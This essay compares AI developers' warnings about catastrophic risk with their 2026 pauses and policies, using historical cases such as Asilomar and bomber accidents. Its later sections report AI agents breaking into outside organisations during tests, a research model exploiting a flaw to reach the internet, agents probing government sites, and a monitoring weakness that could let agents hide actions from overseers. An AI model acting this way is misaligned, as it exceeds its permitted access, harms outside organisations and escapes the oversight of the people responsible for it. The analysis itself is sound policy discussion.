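People often say that the physicists had agreed to go ahead only if the risk was below three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been any higher, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. This is a second-hand report of events 17 years earlier, and it doesn't fit the other evidence. Bethe always said that ignition was impossible, and the 1946 report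 gives no probability.

If Compton did set that limit of three in a million, it was strict by the standards of the AI debate. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The 2 per cent risk that Ines, the head of the AI company, was considering is more than 6,000 times higher.

The physicists would also have struggled to show that the risk was so low. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if they had. The risk would then be 1 in 100,000, over three times Compton's supposed limit, however reassuring the calculation looked. Bomb designers did make a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

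Encouragingly, the physicists investigated a danger to themselves and everyone else even though they feared that Germany was ahead of them. But the investigation took only some calculation, and the answer was the one they wanted. We don't know what they would have done if Bethe had found a 1 per cent risk. AI developers, unlike the physicists, have no equation that could settle whether a system is dangerous before they build it.

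### Bombers and anaesthetists

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. Its planners knew that aircraft crash, and they weighed that risk against the military advantage. In 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Air Force continued the flights but reduced their number.

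In January 1968 another bomber, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near an American base in Greenland. One crew member died, and plutonium contaminated the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. This time the Air Force stopped the flights.

The planners weren't aboard the bombers, and much of the danger fell on foreigners. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory, although its prime minister had privately signalled to the Americans in 1957 that he wouldn't object. The Danes had no way to make the bombers safer. Garfinkel's conditions would lead us to expect all of this, since the weapons were very valuable to their owner and put outsiders at risk.

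By 1968 the United States also had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so it gave up much less by grounding the bombers than it would have in 1960. Similarly, a frightening AI accident may do more to stop a company that has another way to make money than one that doesn't.

Anaesthetists also put other people at risk. The earlier account, in which simple monitoring standards cut their patients' deaths by a factor of a hundred, probably exaggerates the improvement. In 2002 Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, reviewed the published studies and disputed that safety had improved so much. In the hospitals he examined, anaesthesia contributed to about one death per 13,000 operations, only slightly better than the lowest rates of the 1950s. Hospitals were treating older and sicker patients than in the 1950s, so this comparison somewhat understates the progress.

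We can't credit the whole improvement to people noticing a danger they had overlooked, because better equipment and a stronger incentive to improve safety arrived along with the new standards. Devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood became practical only around 1980. Anaesthetists were also paying heavily for malpractice insurance, and in 1982 viewers of an American television documentary heard that anaesthesia would kill or brain-damage 6,000 Americans a year.

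### Scientists who held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules the next year, and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

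These scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt, when they weren't sure there was any danger. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and because their competitors stopped too, few of them lost a discovery to someone else. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned over $200 million, but Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. Agreement at Asilomar might have been harder to reach if many of the scientists there had owned shares in a company like it.

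The recent campaign against mirror bacteria is closer to the AI case, because the scientists fear a catastrophe that could harm them too. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making bacteria from the opposite forms. Such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could digest them. Kate Adamala, a biologist in Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up that research and signed the warning.

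Adamala made a real sacrifice, since scientists build their careers on projects like this. But she could move to related work, and the group thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so nobody had a product to cancel. The group also proposed continuing research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, but not making whole organisms. Not everyone agrees on where research should stop. The case will become a much better guide to AI if someone finds a profitable use for mirror bacteria and scientists still refuse to make them.

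In her essay on slowing down AI, Grace lists valuable technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She is particularly struck that countries barely pursue genetic changes to human babies, even though such changes might make a country more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids them. A scientist who did edit babies' genes in China went to prison.

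Grace's list is strong evidence that people can slow a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that developers will hold themselves back. The regulators who blocked the vaccine trials gave up no profits of their own, and the voters who opposed nuclear power stations mostly didn't own them. A country that edited babies' genes would wait decades for any benefit. Grace also includes biological weapons, but wonders whether they are simply not useful. The United States gave them up in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, but secretly built a huge programme.

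Grace also argues that the economic pressure behind new technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. The delay shows that people can neglect a very valuable invention. This example is less relevant to AI now that large companies are competing to build it.

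An arrangement can be designed so that people lose less by holding back. Grace mentions one that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues made to keep published nuclear research from helping Germany. Journals recorded when they received a paper but delayed publishing it, so the researchers could claim credit for the discovery later. AI researchers could keep the credit for a dangerous idea in the same way, but a company that held back its model would still lose the money from selling access.

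### Stories chosen for their endings

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "not all that rare" for enthusiastic engineers to harm themselves with their inventions. To know how rare it is, we would also have to count the engineers who didn't harm themselves. Those engineers are easy to overlook, because the rocket builder Valier is famous partly for being killed by his engine, and hardly anyone tells stories about rocket builders who took precautions and were unharmed.

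Suppose 1,000 inventors work on dangerous machines, and nine in ten of them are careful.

| Inventors | Number | Chance of being killed by the invention | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Careless | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

Over 90 per cent of the dead would have been careless, so someone who read only about the deaths would think that most people were careless, when the true proportions were nearly the reverse.

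The well-known cases of restraint are also a biased sample. The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is famous because the scientists reached an agreement and the technology turned out well. People forget appeals for caution that everyone ignored, especially if nothing went wrong afterwards. They also rarely hear about engineers who cancelled a dangerous project, so the record could understate how common restraint is as easily as exaggerate it.

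For a fair sample, researchers would choose cases by what people knew at the time rather than by how they turned out. For example, they could list every project since 1900 in which a qualified person warned in writing that the work might kill the people doing it, including projects that were cancelled and ones that went fine. For each, they would record how likely the builders thought the danger was, what they stood to gain, whether they had rivals and how much a precaution would have cost. Ideally, whoever judged whether a warning was serious wouldn't know what happened next. The sample would still miss secret projects and warnings that nobody wrote down.

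Rush, who ignored warnings about the Titan until he died, was an exception among people who built submersibles. According to the Coast Guard, the commercial submersible industry had a strong safety record because it followed established rules, and the Canadian investigators found no other deep-diving submersible with carbon fibre in its hull. Starting with the Titan instead of a list of all commercial submersibles can hide the fact that most builders took good care of their own safety.

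Historical cases can show how people behave when their work might kill them, since someone nearby usually survives to describe it. We can't use these cases to estimate how often projects that could kill everyone do so, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

A single case, even a badly chosen one, can disprove a claim that something never happens. Slotin's accident shows that an expert who fully understands a deadly danger may still fail to take a simple precaution, and Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work before anyone is hurt. Neither case shows whether carelessness or restraint is more likely at an AI company.

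For AI, though, exceptions may matter more than the typical case. As with the unilateralist's curse, one developer as reckless as Rush could be enough to build a dangerous system, however careful the others were. Other submersible builders were safe from Rush's mistakes as long as they stayed out of the Titan, but careful AI developers would have no such protection from a reckless rival.

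## What AI developers say about the danger and what they do

AI developers explain themselves in essays, interviews and social media posts. In 2026 they also stopped some of their work several times, so we can compare what they say about the danger with what they do.

### How dangerous they think AI is

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. According to the Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

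Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it do what its builders intend. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent risk is about 1 per cent a year, ten times the risk a private pilot takes by flying 100 hours a year.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. If so, Anthropic doesn't look much like the companies in Bénabou's model, where denial spreads from the top. However, its leaders may still not feel the fear they express.

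Neither Coxon nor Hubinger thinks the AI now on sale could kill everyone. In the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon says current models can do serious damage but aren't clever enough to cause extinction. He fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and thinks things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic rated the danger of a catastrophe from its models as low, but was less confident of this than before.

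Published estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |
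| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Forecasters in a tournament | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Experts surveyed in late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 5 to 10 per cent when AI Impacts asked some of them specifically about people losing control of AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction. So the answers are rough guesses, and a difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little. Most of these researchers also don't work for frontier developers.

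The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and let them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave competition between developers one of the highest chances, at 16.6 per cent.

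A catastrophe in this study can be far smaller than extinction. The financial threshold is $100 billion, less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. At the American value of a statistical life, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13.2 trillion, 132 times that threshold. The experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for prevention. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the incentives are misaligned. This is right for a financial crash or a cyberattack that developers could escape, but it doesn't follow for extinction, because the developers would die too.

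### The case that the danger is overstated

Some powerful people reject the warnings. Business Today (2026) reports that President Trump called the fears a "hoax" in a conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump's main argument is that slowing down would help China, which is more a reason to tolerate the danger than to think it is small.

Sceptics make a stronger case when they point out that no AI has come close to killing everyone, and that the companies themselves describe the risk from present models as low. People had also switched off some safeguards before the worst incidents of 2026. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) found no consensus among experts on how likely a catastrophe is. But Coxon and Hubinger could accept all of this, because they are worried about systems that don't exist yet. The dispute is mostly about whether AI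 will keep improving as fast as they expect, and whether it will become harder to control as it improves.

Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, said some of them could be "PR and marketing" ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic's public share sales. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical programmer's blog Tech Trenches, makes the case in more detail. It compares the timing of Anthropic's warnings with that of its product launches and share sale, and finds that every warning in 2026 came close to one or the other.

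The blogger admits that he can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launches products so often that a warning on almost any date would fall near a launch. It is also unclear whether frightening people raises a company's value. In September, Amodei's call to slow AI down led investors to sell technology shares. In November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day he announced a delay, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Coxon also fits the theory poorly, since he had just left the company he was supposedly promoting.

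David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, argues that if companies have dangerous models in their laboratories, they should slow down by themselves instead of asking the government to step in. This is a fair objection when the danger comes from one company's own model, but a company that also fears its rivals' models can't remove the danger alone.

### Why they carry on

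Down To Earth gives three main reasons why people who fear AI keep building it: its benefits, the need to learn by building, and the race with rivals.

Amodei feels the first of these personally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself has survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

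The benefits of AI don't justify building it as fast as possible. About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, which he has put at 10 to 25 per cent. If he is right, slowing down is better even for people alive today.

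OpenAI calls its version of learning by building "iterative deployment". It releases each model, learns from its problems and applies the lessons to the next. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If so, developers now have plenty to study without building anything more powerful, which weakens this second reason for continuing.

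Amodei also says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives a subtler reason to stay in the race, which is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

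Dario Amodei admits that setting a good example works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set a good example from second place. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is aiming for in its "race to the top" is still far too low. Amodei's account gives a stronger reason for Anthropic to exist than for it to be first.

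Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he explains their behavior differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his account, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He is only one witness, and he was leaving in protest, but few people have worked at both companies.

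All these reasons are convenient for people who already wanted to build AI, so some may be motivated beliefs, but they may also be true.

### Whether people who carry on can believe what they say

Many critics think that developers who believed their own warnings of extinction would stop building AI. They argue that no salary is worth dying for, so developers who give these warnings and keep working must be lying or deceiving themselves.

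Suppose Priya, an engineer at an AI company, believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she resigned, the company would replace her in a few weeks, so the risk would fall by only one in a million. At the ordinary value of a statistical life, that reduction is worth $13 to her. Even if she values her life at a hundred times as much, it is worth $1,320, far less than the pay she would lose by resigning. Staying can therefore serve her private interest even if she sincerely believes AI is this dangerous.

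The size of the danger doesn't affect this result. If Priya thought the risk was 90 per cent but that her leaving would still lower it by only one in a million, resigning would be worth no more to her than before.

Still, a one-in-a-million risk of death across eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If she cared about strangers nearly as much as about herself, she would resign to save that many. Her staying shows that she either cares about them much less or thinks resigning wouldn't save them. She may even think she makes AI safer by staying, especially if she works on safety.

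A chief executive can usually affect the risk more than an engineer can. A founder with billions of dollars at stake could sincerely believe in the danger and still carry on if closing her company would lower the risk only from 20 to 19 per cent. But if she thought closing it would lower the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, then by the method of comparing whole lives she should carry on only if her fortune made her life at least 12.5 per cent better. That would be hard to believe for someone who was already rich.

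Some critics think a leading company does have that much influence. They argue that if it announced that AI was too dangerous, stopped, and let auditors verify this, then investors, staff and politicians might press its rivals to do the same. Few people inside the companies seem to share this view. Their conduct is therefore equally consistent with sincerely fearing extinction but doubting they can prevent it, and with not fearing it.

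Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for the choice facing worried employees, who can "exit" by leaving or use their "voice" to try to change things from inside. Coxon did both, and a public resignation like his can matter much more than the loss of one researcher. His departure alone probably slowed nobody down, but more than 10 million people saw Hubinger's reply to him, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

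Others had left before him, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. Many more have stayed and spoken up. In July 2026, hundreds of AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for a slowdown. An employee who signs risks much less than one who resigns, and hundreds of signatures can change what each company expects the others to do.

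### What the companies did

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A player in a coordination game who doesn't trust the other players behaves the same way, holding back only when they can't easily overtake it.

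In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Both companies cut back some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI describes its measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

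On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a mistake in the company's systems to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says it used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found several ways out, which the company says it closed before training resumed on 1 October.

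Later that month, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the people monitoring them. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

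OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The next day, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

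| Date | Action | Trigger | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons | Open-ended | The release went ahead |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Competition | Open-ended | All development |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | Concern about what the model could do | About four months | Sales of other models |
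| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and postponed its largest training run | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| August 2026 | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Less risky training |
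| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Security tests using its strongest models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its limits in internal tests | Open-ended | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 2026 | Six companies signed the White House accord | No single incident | Open-ended, but voluntary | Training and sales |
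| November 2026 | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Small-scale research and sales of new models |

### The call to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a more capable swarm with aims as bad as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He warned that people might dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt, or treat it as one company's failure even though similar things had happened at his own company.

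Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. He said that slowing down did not mean stopping. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on outside evaluators.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within a day or so and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were much less keen. Trump refused, and Beijing denounced the plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest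 Test* by Alberto, a writer on AI.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

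Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training a record-breaking model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He supposes that rapid self-improvement, once it starts, might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level of ability.

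| Wait after each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | About 1 year |
| 90 days | About 1½ years |

The longer waits would add up to roughly the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but the wait Anthropic has adopted would not. These totals overstate the delay to research, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

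OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's second essay and called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Amodei made a similar promise, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

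These promises mean little unless people know what would trigger them. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible, or why he expects to notice if it isn't. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI gave no numerical limit or date and named nobody to enforce one. If Anthropic or OpenAI said in advance which test result would make it stop, outsiders could later check whether it had kept its word. They might want to check because Anthropic dropped a promise in February.

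A company can also tell politicians something different from what it tells the public. Tech Trenches describes a draft law that, according to Politico, Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. In November, Amodei instead called for a federal law that let states go further and let regulators block training as well as releases. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, since one of its staff had promised to revise the part about state rules.

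### What made them stop

Developers do respond to some dangers. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own tests, and outsiders learned of this from a newspaper, so it is hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. In October it had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, in a document where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

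It is much harder to show that the developers paused because they feared dying. The pauses in August followed attacks on organisations that could complain, sue and talk to reporters. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company's September pause came within hours of disclosing that agents had probed American government websites. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would have had reason to pause each time.

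Even the actions without an outside victim made commercial sense. Customers don't want a model that ignores its instructions. A company that delays training to prevent the theft of its next model also protects its most valuable property. Fear of death may still have played a part, but ordinary business reasons could explain nearly everything in the table.

The short pauses don't prove that developers are fearless either. Suppose Ines, the head of the hypothetical AI company, delays her $500 million gain by 11 days, which costs her about $750,000 at 5 per cent interest. If she values her life at a hundred times the ordinary figure, the delay is worthwhile for her own safety only if it lowers her risk of death by at least 1 in 1,800. That is a lot to expect from software repairs when even the pessimists think present models can't cause extinction. A selfish developer who was terrified of future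 AI might therefore not have paused at all. A developer who did pause probably also cared about the company's reputation or other people.

Critics have a strong case that the pauses were too short to have much effect. In September, OpenAI spent 11 days improving the barriers around its models. These barriers matter, but improving them didn't give the models better aims, and Hubinger worries that nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with one ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down and two more in November, three weeks before his second.

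Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's plan to mean slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and says the only safe course is to stop. Slowing down helps if the driver can see the edge shortly before reaching it, but much less if he can't, as when an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

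Outsiders also can't check how much the companies slowed down. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to start. Evaluators inside the companies could help. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October and found that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, according to Tech Trenches, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

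A better test of whether developers fear for their own lives would be whether they take precautions that customers can't notice, courts can't punish them for omitting, and rivals can exploit. For example, a developer might delay a model for a long time to look for hidden aims, even though it had passed every ordinary test. Anthropic's work on alignment during its six-week delay comes closest, but it also worked on preventing theft during that time, so it is hard to tell which concern motivated the delay.

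### Whether warning shots deter

Tan's model predicts that warning shots will do little to slow a race and may even speed up developers who think they are safer than their rivals. Amodei describes Anthropic as a highly responsible company, so it is the kind of developer that might have sped up after the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei used the attack to argue for slowing down, and OpenAI stopped some of its training. That counts against the simplest version of Tan's prediction. Coxon, who is otherwise pessimistic, thinks warning shots have made agreements between American companies more likely. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators supports this view.

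But the companies gave up only weeks, and none of them believed it was about to win the race. Tan was writing about a race to build AI that could do all human mental work, where the prize for coming first might be enormous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause. It had surely planned the launch beforehand, so it wasn't exploiting the pause, but it didn't wait for the pause to end either. Governments have behaved more as Tan expected. The US and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's plan, although they have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

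Tan also conceded that a bad enough accident could slow the race by leading to new rules. By the start of December 2026 the companies were asking for such rules, but had only the voluntary accord. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. To help, the company decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as the closest thing to an IQ score. If its rivals do the same, each company will find it easier to tell whether the others are holding back, and also when one of them is about to win. In Tan's model, that is when the others are most tempted to rush.
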